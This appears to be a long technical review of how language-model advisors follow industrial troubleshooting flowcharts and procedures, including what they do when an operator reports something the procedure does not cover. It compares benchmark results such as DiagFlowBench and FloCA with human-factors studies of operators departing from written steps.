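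In the same case, the user first says that the laptop's fan never runs, and four messages later says "Yes, the fan is running when it overheats." FloCA follows the second statement and reaches the right end. An advisor that relied on the first statement would presumably have taken the other branch and failed the test. Zou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the simulated users for contradictions with the original dialogues, and it reported none in any experiment. The check evidently missed this one, so errors by the simulated user may have caused some of the failures in the table. A real operator could contradict an earlier report just as easily, and FloCA has no step for pointing that out.

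### Which part of the design helps

Zou and colleagues also removed parts of FloCA one at a time, using GPT-5:

| Version | Right end | Right path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FloCA | 91.92% | 90.88% |
| Model picks the starting node from the whole chart | 84.67% | 83.02% |
| Model picks the next node from the current one and its neighbours | 91.30% | 90.26% |
| Model works out its place from the conversation after a side question | 90.68% | 89.64% |

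The choice of starting step matters most. When GPT-5 chose it from the whole chart, the right-end score fell below the 87.16% that GPT-5 reached without the program. This is probably because the program only moves forward, so a conversation that starts on the wrong branch can't get back, while a model with the whole chart in its prompt can still jump to the correct branch.

When GPT-5 chose the next node itself, its score fell by only 0.6 points, or about three conversations. It still received only the current node and its immediate neighbours, so much of FloCA's benefit seems to come from tracking the current node and limiting the choice to adjacent steps. Having a program make the move does guarantee that the move is legal.

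### Permitted moves and misread replies

FloCA guarantees that every move follows an edge of the chart. Even if the model misreads a message, the program can't create a node or skip from one branch to another. The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of the reply, because the model still rewrites the node's text for the user.

The guarantee helped most in the comparison with a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training on example conversations. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on PFDial, a Chinese dataset that breaks flowchart conversations into single steps. They then tested the models on full conversations that another model had written from the charts' paths. On unfamiliar charts, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) gave an empty reply or a step that matched no node in 48.31% of conversations. With FloCA this never happened, and the right-end score rose from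 2.88% to 70.19%.

The case against fine-tuning is weaker for the other model, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters). On the same unfamiliar charts, the fine-tuned version reached the right end in 66.34% of conversations and covered the right path in 37.50%. With FloCA and no fine-tuning, the figures were 65.14% and 39.66%. The unfamiliar charts had more than twice as many branches as the familiar ones, and a small model that often picks the wrong label will leave the right path even if the chart allows every move it makes.

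For GPT-5 on FloDial, wrong labels account for practically all the remaining failures. Zou and colleagues found that they caused 8.07% of all test conversations to fail, and 8.08% missed the right end. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong labels caused 16.14% of conversations to fail. They sorted GPT-5's mistakes into three types:

| Type of error | Share | Question and reply | Model's label | Correct label |
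| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply is ambiguous or indirect | 40% | Has a fusible link blown? The user agrees to check. | yes | no |
| Model misses part of the meaning | 48% | Has a fusible link blown? The user says it looks okay. | yes | no |
| Model trips over a negative question | 12% | Is nothing showing on the screen? The user sees nothing. | no | yes |

In the last two types, which make up 60% of the errors, the reply contained the answer and GPT-5 still got it wrong.

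The ambiguous replies have a different cause. In the example, the advisor asked, "Can you check if a fusible link has blown?" and the user replied, "Yes, I can check that." "Has the fusible link blown?" would have been harder to misunderstand. FloCA lets the model reword each node to sound natural, and here the polite wording probably helped cause the mistake. A plant could avoid some of these errors by using fixed wording for its questions and rewriting any that ask whether something is *not* the case.

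The user's "yes" was also an off-procedure input, in this report's terms, because it didn't establish whether the link had blown. The test's intended path was labeled "no", but a reader couldn't have inferred that from the reply. The model should have asked again, and choosing "yes" was forced mapping. An external program doesn't prevent forced mapping, but it ensures that a wrong choice can only lead to a node next to the current one. It also records which label the model chose, so an investigator can find the turn where the conversation went wrong.

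FloCA can't go back to an earlier step either. Zou and colleagues give the example of a user who first thinks a fuse has blown and later finds it intact. On the conveyor, an operator at N3 might realise that the needle belonged to another gauge and the tension had been fine. The only edge out of N3 leads to N6, so the program can't return to N1. FloCA also assumes one connected graph, with no links to other pages or charts, although the factory charts described earlier have symbols for those links.

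All these results come from conversations that the chart could handle. The side questions test whether an advisor can pause the procedure and resume it, not whether it can recognise a symptom that the chart lacks. GPT-5 paused and resumed fairly well even without help from the program, as the last version in the list of removed parts shows.

### One step at a time

Language models also depart from procedures when no operator is involved. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 2,000 tasks based on standard operating procedures from 12 business fields, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and dangerous goods. In each task, an agent (a language model that can call software tools) must carry out a written procedure by itself. Domain experts wrote the procedures, while AI generated the tools and data for experts to check. The best success rates ranged from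 57% to 100% depending on the field. Newer models weren't always better. With the same agent design, Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4% of tasks and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3%.

Success here means a correct result, which an agent can get without following the procedure. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, used the SOP-Bench tasks to measure how often that happens. In 15,475 runs, they gave four open models the same procedures in two ways. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server sent one instruction at a time and waited for the model to report finishing it before sending the next.

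They counted a run as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the tools that the task required. The right-hand columns below count only correct answers from such runs, as a share of all runs:

| Model | Followed, whole procedure | Followed, one step at a time | Correct and followed, whole procedure | Correct and followed, one step at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
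| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

Even when given the full text, models left out more than half the required tools in 5% to 24% of runs. In the tasks on checking business customers, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from such runs. Schabert and Peters' measure shows only that these runs used fewer than half the required tools, although they say at one point that the runs used none. Either way, a plant that took a correct answer as proof that the checks had been done would often be wrong.

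Releasing one step at a time cut such answers from between 2.1% and 4.5% of all runs to 0.2% or 0.3%. Some of that drop comes from the set-up, since the model can't get the next instruction without reporting on the last. The half-the-tools threshold is also lenient, because it ignores the order of the calls and whether the model used the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the smallest model still gained from the stepwise method, but the strongest ones did worse with it. GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They warn that this stricter count is uncertain too, because the benchmark doesn't list exactly which tools each task needs.

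The method suits a checklist better than a flowchart. On two tasks that branch heavily, video classification and the harder of two fraud procedures, the share of correct answers from runs that followed the procedure fell by 21.6 and 14 points, averaged over the four models. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model's inability to look ahead. Their server releases steps but doesn't choose a branch based on the previous step's result, which they leave to future work. FloCA already chooses the branch based on the user's reply, but the reply has to be interpreted correctly.

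A model that sees only one step at a time also can't make up for a badly written procedure. In a customer service pilot, the procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was resolved. Models working stepwise escalated cases unnecessarily and scored 14 points lower than models given the full text. After another agent corrected the order, the gap shrank to 4 points. The step records made the fault easy to find, but the models followed the faulty order until someone looked. Each stepwise run also cost two to three times as much.

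### When the model has only its memory of the procedure

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that had no document to consult and had to recall emergency procedures from their training. The models acted as copilots in simulated emergencies on two light aircraft, working the switches while a human captain was assumed to be flying. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and broke no safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs and the weakest in 12.3%. Each model tried every task three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on 53.4% of tasks.

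These scores don't measure departures from a procedure that the model has in its prompt, so they aren't comparable with those from *One Step at a Time*. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical result, such as restarting the engine, but left some other required setting undone. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps appeared in another attempt at the same task. The models could produce these steps but didn't do so reliably, a problem that a written list directly addresses.

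Other errors came from reasoning that sounded sensible. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs by four models and found that in 39.1% the model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the aircraft's handbook. For an engine fire on the twin-engined Piper, the handbook says to open the cowl flap, which controls cooling air through the engine, but three of the four models closed it to starve the fire of air.

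Stronger models improved less on tasks where several models shared such a mistaken reason. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on those 20 tasks, compared with 80% on 20 others that the weakest models found equally hard. General knowledge of aircraft seems to help least when the right action depends on the particular machine.

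## How and why operators depart from the written steps

In FloDial and PFDial, the user's answers come from paths through a flowchart. Operators at a real machine notice things the chart's author never thought of, do steps early, take back what they said, and report two things at once. The procedure contains a correct reply to only some of these departures.

### Departures on the conveyor

The examples below use the drifting-belt procedure, in which a "yes" to the tension question at N1 leads to the tail-roller check at N2 and a "no" leads to the tensioner adjustment at N3.

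| Departure | Example | Correct reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A symptom with no branch | At N1: "The tail roller bearing is squealing." | Not in the procedure |
| A specific fault not listed at this step | At N1: "The lock nut on the tensioner has sheared." | Not in the procedure |
| An unrelated question | At N2: "Who has the key to the stores?" | Not in the procedure |
| A skipped or reordered step | At N1: "I've already re-aligned the tail pulley and it still drifts." | Ask about tension (N1) |
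| A correction of an earlier answer | At N3: "I read the wrong gauge. Tension's fine." | Go to N2, though no edge leads there from N3 |
| A vague report | At N1: "It's about where it usually is." | Ask again whether tension is in the marked range |
| An answer with something new added | At N1: "Tension's in range, but the tail roller guard is hanging off." | N2 follows from the answer; nothing covers the guard |

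The model should abstain on the squeal, the sheared nut and the stores key, but some are harder to decline than others. The stores key is easy because it clearly isn't a step in the chart. The sheared nut is harder because it sounds like a reason to adjust the tensioner, although an adjustment may not hold without the nut.

The correction exposes a weakness in DiagFlowBench's definitions. The only label at N3 is "done", which "Tension's fine" doesn't entail, so no step counts as correct under the closed-world rule, even though N2 plainly is.

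The loose guard poses the same problem as the cracked insert described earlier, but the danger is more immediate. N2 follows correctly from the answer, but it sends the operator to inspect a roller with its guard hanging off. A sensible advisor would hold N2 until someone has fixed the guard.

### Two published classifications

Gil de Avalle and colleagues sort the 1,654 off-procedure reports in DiagFlowBench into three categories. A coverage gap (50.5% of reports) is a symptom for which the procedure has no branch. In their example, a technician who should be checking incoming parts for burrs mentions a faint scoring mark on a guide rail. An undocumented malfunction (29.7%) is a specific fault, identified by a part or a reading, that matches no label at the current step. An unrelated question (19.8%) falls outside the diagnosis, such as a request for the lockout-tagout procedures for cutting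 and locking off a machine's power before work on it.

The percentages don't show how often each kind of departure happens in a factory, because the team assigned the categories in rotation. The conversations averaged about two planned departures each, so the rotation probably also explains why the first category is the largest.

Coverage gaps are also hard to tell apart from undocumented malfunctions. The report of the scoring mark names a part and gives a length of 15 mm, which are the details the instructions for an undocumented malfunction require. Unrelated questions are easier to distinguish, and models decline them much more readily.

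A more serious problem is that nobody checked the reports against the whole chart at this stage. The prompts for the writing and verifying models contain only the current step and its labels. A report treated as a coverage gap could therefore be covered by a branch elsewhere in the chart, like the caked muck reported at N1 in an earlier example. An advisor that pointed the operator to that branch might well be marked down for forced mapping. Although the writing model was instructed to write something uncovered, the verifier rejected 437 of the 2,110 planned reports, about a fifth, because it judged that they matched a label.

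*FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) classifies departures in a different setting, where a language model helps someone through a routine such as booking a hospital appointment. In intent switching, the user changes or cancels the request, for example by asking for Hospital B halfway through booking at Hospital A. In procedure jumping, the user skips a step or returns to an earlier one. For example, one sample user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before the system has booked anything. In irrelevant answering, the user avoids the question by changing the subject or asking a rhetorical question.

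In the conveyor example, saying "leave the drift, line 3 has stopped" would be intent switching, and re-aligning the pulley early would be procedure jumping. Asking "Why does this always happen on nights?" would be irrelevant answering.

Most of these departures have a correct reply inside the workflow, but they still make the model fail more often. On Shi and colleagues' own dataset, GPT-4o running in the FlowAgent system achieved the user's main goals in 67.7% of ordinary conversations and 32.0% of those with departures. The share of subtasks completed fell less, from 85% to 75%. Shi and colleagues call the decline slight, which fits the subtask figure better than the success rate.

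FlowAgent's categories don't include unexpected symptoms. That makes sense for a booking, where the user decides which hospital they want and can't be wrong about it. But a machine's condition doesn't depend on what the operator wants, and the operator may discover it, misread it or describe it badly.

DiagFlowBench covers the discoveries but leaves out skipped steps, corrections and vague reports. Neither classification has a category for an operator who answers the question and adds something new, as in the cracked-insert report. DiagFlowBench's operators return to the script on the next turn whatever the advisor has told them, though an operator with a squealing bearing would probably mention it again.

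Both classifications rest on simulated speech. Gil de Avalle and colleagues say they had no access to real logs from a deployed advisor, and Shi and colleagues had a language model play the users. The dashboard on the Bosch production line comes closer to real evidence, because it lists technicians' questions that matched no past event. However, that system searches maintenance records and doesn't lead anyone through a flowchart. How often operators make each kind of departure mid-procedure is still unknown.

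### Emergencies that the procedures did not fully fit

Nuclear control rooms are a demanding test of whether people can simply follow the steps, because crews there must work through detailed emergency procedures. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) used the training simulators of two American plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, most with four or five members, went through two simulated emergencies, and the researchers analysed videotapes of 38 cases.

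One emergency was a leak of reactor coolant into a connected system. The other was a loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, complicated by a leaking relief valve. Each plant ran its own version of both.

The team found six kinds of situation in which crews had to work out for themselves what was going on:

- A step told them to find and isolate a leak, without telling them how.
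- A procedure with the right guidance existed, but the permitted moves between procedures didn't always lead to it.
- They had to judge whether the plant's behaviour came from a fault or from actions already taken.
- Some steps didn't suit the circumstances.
- The path through the procedures was unproductive, and they had to change it.
- They had to weigh competing safety goals before starting a safety system.

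An advisor built like FloCA, the system described earlier that moves only along a chart's edges, could not have reached the procedure either.

After crews had restored the water supply, the rules required them to return to the reactor shutdown procedure, where some steps didn't suit the circumstances because they would have cut off the water again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. A background document for the procedures already described the conflict and left it to the operators' judgement. An advisor that recommended those steps would have kept to the permitted moves, and a benchmark would have marked it correct.

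The crews' judgement wasn't always right. The same procedure also called for using a safety system, and crews had to decide whether the falling readings came from the cooling they had caused or from a fault. Two crews blamed the cooling and decided not to use the system, but the relief valve was leaking. In every scenario, at least one crew struggled to find the source of the problem.

Some crews kept too closely to the text instead. In the other version of the same emergency, a caution allowed them to start the safety system at their own discretion if conditions "degraded". Most didn't realise they had this choice, and most let conditions get worse until they reached a criterion with more explicit instructions.

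Roth and colleagues chose scenarios in which judgement was likely to matter, so the study can't show how common such situations are. The procedures dated from the early 1990s, and the crews were trained and could discuss decisions among themselves. The study does establish that a competent crew can have good reason to reject an approved step, even where the rules on following procedures are strict.

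### Why maintenance crews work without the document

Maintenance crews often have less written guidance to follow. Antonovsky, Pollock and Straker interviewed 38 technicians, coordinators and supervisors at a major oil and gas producer for *Identification of the Human Factors Contributing to Maintenance Failures*. Each person described a maintenance failure they knew about, which could be a job that left the fault in place, went off plan or caused problems later. The interview then covered 27 possible contributing factors.

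At this company, problems with procedures contributed to 45% of the failures, and violations of procedures to 18%. The figure for violations is low partly because the company had written down so little. The maintenance staff said that procedures covered relatively few of their tasks. A language model advisor in such a plant would have no written procedure to draw on for much of the work.

Mistaken assumptions were the most common factor, contributing to 79% of the failures. People had tried to solve a problem without enough accurate information, or from past experience alone. In one case they blamed a stoppage on a faulty component, when the real cause was inadequate cooling of that component. These failures are a useful corrective to the nuclear study because experienced staff trusted their own judgement and were wrong.

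Violations and poor procedures were also the only factors with a statistically significant link to the severity of a failure (p = 0.042 and p = 0.049). With 27 factors tested, one or two such results would turn up by chance, so this is weak evidence of a real link. Severe failures were also over-represented, making up 34% of the interviews but 20% of the company's records.

Aircraft technicians have a manual for nearly every task and a duty to use it, yet some don't read it fully. Ha and colleagues review the research on why. Technicians often think their own experience or preferred technique works better than the written method, they find manuals badly organised and hard to read, and they work to tight schedules. In 2014 work cited in the review, Zafiharimalala and colleagues found that someone who followed every step as written would be very unlikely to finish in the time allowed. If that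 is right, the schedule depends on technicians departing from the manual.

Manuals also leave gaps that technicians have to fill. According to Ha and Islam, aircraft manuals don't list hand tools, and they often name a special tool only at the step that needs it. A technician who works strictly in order may have to stop halfway through a job and walk back to the store for a tool, so it makes sense to read ahead.

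Operators cannot read ahead when an advisor releases one step at a time. A question about which tools the whole job requires would look like a departure from the current step, even though the manual and the parts catalogue contain most of the answer. Ha and Islam added a table that links tasks to tools to their search system. The extended system returned the right tools, or correctly returned none, for six of eight test questions and gave incomplete lists for the other two.

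### Texas City and the cost of departing

In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 during the start-up of a raffinate splitter, a type of distillation column. PTQ (2026), a trade magazine for the refining industry, lists several departures from the written start-up procedure. Operators lit burners before establishing a flow of product out of the unit, and they heated the unit 50% faster than the procedure specified. They ran a control valve by hand when it should have been half open under automatic control. They also acknowledged a high-level alarm without acting on it. A second alarm was faulty, and nobody had repaired it.

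The Mogford Report, an inquiry commissioned by BP, named the start-up procedure and the use of operating knowledge as one of four critical factors. A later review, quoted by PTQ, blames management for failing to update the procedures. When written steps no longer match the plant, operators learn not to rely on them and work out their own. The psychologist James Reason called such departures "necessary violations", because people can't do the job without them.

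This drift happens gradually. A plant replaces equipment but puts off revising the document, and experienced operators find better methods and pass them on by word of mouth, as with the private "black books" that HSE describes.

An advisor tied to an outdated procedure would treat an accurate report as a departure. Suppose the conveyor's new tensioner has a digital display and no marked range. At N1, the operator reads out a number that entails neither "yes" nor "no". The advisor should abstain. It should also pass the report to whoever maintains the procedure, because the fault is in the document.

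Texas City is just as much a case against departing from procedures. Operators ignored a limit on the heating rate and a rule about outflow. Both look sound, and ignoring them was part of the sequence that led to the explosion. The document was outdated, which may explain why operators stopped trusting its steps. Once people know that some steps are wrong, they struggle to tell which ones still protect them.

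PTQ applies Reason's idea more widely. It cites data from the ASM Consortium, an industry group, in which 29% of failures came from people not following procedures, and argues that many of these departures were probably reasonable responses to unreliable documents. That may be true, but the percentage doesn't distinguish them from cases in which someone skipped a good step.

Antonovsky and colleagues describe another case, in which a technician's improvisation nearly caused an explosion on a floating oil production vessel. A water seal kept air out of the storage tanks, and the gauge that showed the water level had become hard to read. The company considered new designs but never introduced one, so the technician modified the gauge. His version included an elbow joint, which eventually corroded and let the water drain out. Poisonous gas escaped from the tank, and air reached the explosive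 hydrocarbons inside. He had modified equipment rather than skipped a written step, but he too was solving a real problem in a way that must have looked harmless.

An operator who tells the advisor "I did it a different way" may have found a fault in the procedure or made a dangerous mistake, and the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which. If the advisor approves the change, it gives the plant's approval to something nobody has reviewed. Repeating the written step may also be wrong, as the nuclear crews found. The safest reply is usually to stop and refer the change to someone who can judge it.

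### Shorthand and misleading words

Operators who are following the procedure may also word their reports differently from it. Maintenance staff write in abbreviations and fragments. To imitate this, Gil de Avalle and colleagues had a model rewrite each DiagFlowBench conversation as if a technician were typing quickly on a tablet or radio. The rewritten versions have typos, missing punctuation and clipped phrases such as "insertion depth ok" for "the insertion depth is within specification". The published results combine the original and rewritten conversations, so they don't show how many model errors the shorthand caused.

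The paper cites Antonovsky and colleagues for its claim that operators rarely use a procedure's exact terms. This is weak support because the interviews were about what contributes to failures, not how people word requests. The wire-harness study described earlier is better evidence because it compared the two vocabularies directly.

A simple measure of word overlap shows how wording can mislead in both directions. Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two together:

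*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

N2's question is "Is material built up on the tail roller?" One operator replies, "Muck caked all round the back drum." This means yes, but the only word it shares with the question is "the". The two texts contain 14 different words, so their similarity is 1/14, or 0.07. Another operator says, "The material on the tail roller is splitting," where "material" means the roller's rubber covering. This reply and the question share six of their nine different words, so the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67, although the reply gives no information about build-up.

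The report about the muck looks uncovered even though the procedure covers it, but a good language model would probably understand it, because models don't choose a step by counting shared words. The report about the splitting cover is more dangerous. It looks covered but isn't, and the models tested in DiagFlowBench made most of their forced mappings on reports that resembled the procedure's text.

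Shorthand can also hide what the operator actually checked. The rewriting in DiagFlowBench treats "insertion depth ok" as equivalent to "within specification", which is correct within the benchmark. In a plant, "ok" may mean that someone measured the depth, or only that it looked about the same as the day before. At N1, an operator could report "tension ok" after reading the gauge or after pressing the belt with a thumb. An advisor can find out which by asking for the reading.

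An operator's report can match a label exactly and still be wrong. One failure described in the oil and gas interviews was a spill from an open valve that the worker had assumed was working. "If you close a valve, you assume it's closed," he told the interviewer. If he had told an advisor that the valve was closed, his report would have passed every test of whether it matched the procedure.

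## What models return when the procedure has no answer

When an operator at the tension check reports a squealing bearing, an advisor can invent a step, pick a real step that doesn't fit, or decline. The flowchart studies described so far don't measure how often each happens. Gil de Avalle and colleagues designed DiagFlowBench to measure this and tested ten language models on it.

### From fifty flowcharts to 1,676 conversations

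All fifty flowcharts come from one maker of consumer products. They are confidential, so the team disguised them. One model listed the names that could identify the company. After those names were replaced, the company's experts confirmed that the order of steps, the branches and the points for escalating a fault had not changed. Another model then rewrote each chart for an abstract industrial setting, so the released charts keep the structure of the originals but not their wording.

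Together, the fifty charts contain 1,567 nodes, of which 421 are decisions and 179 are end points. The smallest chart has 7 nodes and no decisions, and the largest has 60 nodes and 21 decisions. Five charts have 23 nodes, 28 edges and 7 decisions each, and several others have nearly the same counts, so some may be variants of a single design, which would make the benchmark less varied than a set of fifty separate designs.

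The team picked paths through each chart until they covered every branch and every kind of ending, with a cap so that the biggest charts didn't dominate. For each of the 507 paths, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote what a cooperative operator would say at every step, then produced the shorthand version described earlier. One attempt failed, leaving 1,013 conversations.

Each cooperative conversation then got a twin that follows the same path, except that at one or more random points before the end, the operator reports something the procedure does not cover. Twins contain two such reports on average and seven at most.

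Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote these reports, then screened them and rejected about a fifth. This left 168 conversations with no off-procedure report, and the team dropped them. Two doctoral students read the rest and found 19 reports with phrases that revealed their purpose and that no operator would use. The team removed the seven conversations containing those reports, which left 838 pairs, or 1,676 conversations, with 1,654 off-procedure reports.

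The students missed at least one giveaway. In the paper's example of an undocumented malfunction, a cracked insert, the operator adds that the crack isn't "documented anywhere in this procedure". A model needs little skill to decline when the operator has already said that the procedure doesn't cover the problem. If many of the reports contain hints like this, models would do worse with real operators than they did in this test.

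### What the prompt required

The prompt contained the whole chart, so no errors came from search. Under the prompt's rules, the model had to give exactly one next action per turn, in one to three sentences, and every suggestion had to match a node. At an end point, the model had to say that the procedure was over and suggest nothing more.

The paper is inconsistent about how the models were supposed to handle a report that matched nothing in the procedure. Its discussion describes models that give an inapplicable answer "even when explicitly requested to abstain". But the prompt printed in its appendix doesn't mention such reports, and a rule requiring one action per turn discourages abstaining. The limitations section largely acknowledges this, calling the forced-mapping rates "an upper region" that an explicit option to decline would probably lower.

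The instruction matters a good deal when interpreting the results, because a model that declined to answer was not strictly following it, and a plant could write a better one.

At the end points, the prompt told the model to stop. GPT-4o Mini stopped at only 38.8% of them, while Qwen3 235B stopped at 98.5%. This is only a partial check on how much an explicit instruction helps, because a model must also notice that it has reached the end. Still, the results suggest that some models keep naming steps even when clearly told not to.

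### The three outcomes in symbols

Suppose the conversation is at node *v*, the operator reports *o*, and the model recommends step *a*. Write *o* ⊨ ℓ if the report entails the label ℓ, and *a* = ∅ if the reply names no step. The report is off-procedure when *o* ⊨ ℓ is false for every label in *L*(*v*), the list of labels on the edges out of *v*. The possible outcomes are then:

| Outcome | Condition | Reply to the squealing bearing at N1 |
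| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | *a* ≠ ∅ and *a* ∉ *V* | Replace the bearing |
| Forced mapping | *a* ∈ *V*, and *o* entails the label of no edge into *a* | Clean the tail roller |
| Abstention | *a* = ∅ | The procedure doesn't cover this; ask the maintenance lead |

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the replies using a looser version of these conditions. It received the list of nodes, the operator's report and the model's reply, but not the node the conversation had reached, and chose one label for each reply. A reply was fabrication if it included any action missing from the list. It was forced mapping if it suggested a specific node as though the procedure covered the report. It was abstention if it recognised that the report fell outside the procedure and then declined, redirected the operator or asked for clarification.

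A program scored the on-procedure turns using a crude method. It found the node that shared the most words with the reply, measured by the Jaccard similarity explained earlier, and marked the reply correct if that node was the right next step. The team required a similarity of at least 0.05, which they chose by testing how well that threshold separated 8,610 on-procedure operator turns from 1,399 off-procedure ones. The threshold reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.924 out of 1, slightly below the 0.925 that a rule accepting every turn would have reached.

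The useless threshold probably does little harm, since a reply still has to match the right node better than any other. But a reply that paraphrases the right step may share more words with a wrong step, so step accuracy is only a rough measure.

### What the ten models did

The table lists the models from least to most forced mapping. Parameters, given in billions, are the numbers a model learns in training. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and that fraction is in brackets. All other values are percentages.

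| Model | Parameters (used per word) | Step accuracy | Stopped at the end | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 (all) | 85.0 | 83.4 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 81.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 (12) | 70.3 | 86.1 | 4.1 | 22.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 84.0 | 71.8 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 72.0 |
| Mistral Small | 24 (all) | 73.6 | 79.6 | 5.3 | 27.6 | 67.1 |
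| Qwen3 235B | 235 (22) | 73.7 | 98.5 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17) | 82.8 | 72.8 | 5.0 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | undisclosed | 75.4 | 38.8 | 5.3 | 36.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 (5.1) | 76.2 | 74.4 | 2.2 | 43.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 (17) | 79.2 | 61.6 | 8.6 | 51.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 (3) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 5.1 | 67.4 | 27.4 |

Eight of the ten models abstained more often than they did anything else. When models failed to abstain on off-procedure reports, they chose a real step from the procedure 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. They made this error, called forced mapping, far more often when the report concerned the equipment than when the operator asked about something unrelated.

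Step accuracy doesn't indicate which models are prone to force-mapping. Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3 30B have almost the same step accuracy for on-procedure turns, at 70.3% and 70.1%, but Qwen3 30B force-mapped three times as often.

Even at 85% accuracy per turn, a model would get every turn of a ten-turn conversation right only about 20% of the time if its errors were independent. In the FloDial tests described earlier, the same Llama 3.3 model rarely reached the correct endpoint, even with the chart in its prompt. DiagFlowBench is an easier test because its operator stays on the correct path whatever the model recommends.

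### Why a low fabrication rate is not a safety measure

GPT-OSS 120B fabricated steps less often than any other model, on 2.2% of off-procedure reports, but it force-mapped another 43.1% to real steps that nothing in the report supported. Out of 1,654 reports, that is about 36 invented steps and 713 unsupported real ones.

A plant that picked its advisor by fabrication rate would prefer GPT-OSS to Llama 3.3, which fabricated on 3.0% of reports. Over the whole benchmark, this choice would avoid about 13 invented steps but add about 450 forced mappings.

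The rates of fabrication, forced mapping and abstention add up to 100%, so a model with a low fabrication rate may mostly force reports onto existing nodes, mostly abstain, or do some of each. A program that answered every report with a random node from the chart would never fabricate, but it would also never abstain, and its advice would be useless.

Fabrication is still worth measuring, since an invented step may skip a lockout or overload a part. But checking only whether each recommended step exists in the chart misses the larger part of the problem, so a plant that reports the result as its advisor's error rate understates that rate.

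### Size, age and reasoning

Gil de Avalle and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its age nor a reasoning design reliably predicts how it handles reports the procedure does not cover. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, abstained slightly more than Qwen3 235B, which has nearly ten times as many. Llama 3.3 did better than both newer Llama 4 models. The commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, had no clear advantage over models anyone can download.

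The conclusion is too strong where it concerns model size. The panel contains two pairs of models from the same family and generation, and the larger model in each pair did much better. The smaller Qwen3 model abstained 27.4% of the time and the larger one 64.9%, while Llama 4 Scout abstained 39.4% of the time and Maverick 65.7%. Total size is a poor predictor of abstention across families, but a plant choosing between two versions of the same model has some reason to try the larger one first.

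The number of parameters a model uses for each word also correlates with the results better than its total size does. Llama 3.3 uses the most and force-mapped least, while Qwen3 30B uses the fewest and force-mapped most. Nemotron 3 Super doesn't fit the pattern, and neither do the Llama 4 models, which use the same number of parameters per word but got very different results. With only eight models of known size, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

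The evidence on model age is also limited. The Llama comparison shows that a newer model can be worse, so the test is worth repeating after every upgrade. But Llama 3.3 and the Llama 4 models differ in design as well as age, and Nemotron 3 Super, the only 2026 model in the panel, came second.

The team ran both Qwen3 models in a mode that writes out a chain of thought before replying. One had the lowest abstention rate of all the models tested, and the other ranked in the middle. The team did not run the same models with this mode switched off, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 Super as built for agentic reasoning, although the paper doesn't class it with the reasoning models. If it belongs there, the group includes one of the best models as well as the worst. Reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain, but the team tested too few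 models to show that it makes abstaining less likely.

### What the rates mean for a whole conversation

A forced-mapping rate applies to one off-procedure report, and an operator may make several in one job. If a model force-maps each report with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one forced mapping in *n* reports is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Conversations in the benchmark average two reports each. With two reports, the chance of at least one unjustified step is 1 − 0.744² = 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (*f* = 0.256) and 1 − 0.843² = 0.29 for Llama 3.3 (*f* = 0.157), the best model in the panel. With seven reports, the most in any conversation, the chance for Llama 3.3 would be about 70%.

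Errors probably aren't independent, though, because some charts are harder than others and models seldom recover on the turn after an error. If errors cluster, fewer conversations are affected, but those have more wrong steps. In the extreme case where Gemini force-maps either both reports or neither, the share of conversations affected falls from 45% to 25.6%.

These results don't predict how many conversations would go wrong in a working plant, because the team chose how many off-procedure reports each conversation would contain. If an operator follows the chart to the end without noticing anything odd, the model has nothing to force-map.

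### What the benchmark can't show

The paper says that the low fabrication rates confirm that grounding "successfully prevents models from inventing steps". The experiment can't confirm this, because in every conversation the models had both the flowchart and the rule that every suggestion must correspond to a node. They might have invented few steps without them. A fairer comparison would keep the flowchart and remove the rule. Removing the flowchart would make a poor comparison, since a model that has never seen it could match its steps only by luck.

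The same gap affects the paper's main interpretation, "hallucination displacement", in which a grounded model, barred from inventing a step, misuses a real one instead. This is plausible, but showing it would require measuring both errors with and without grounding. The results establish that forced mapping is common in models grounded in this way, but not whether grounding made it more common.

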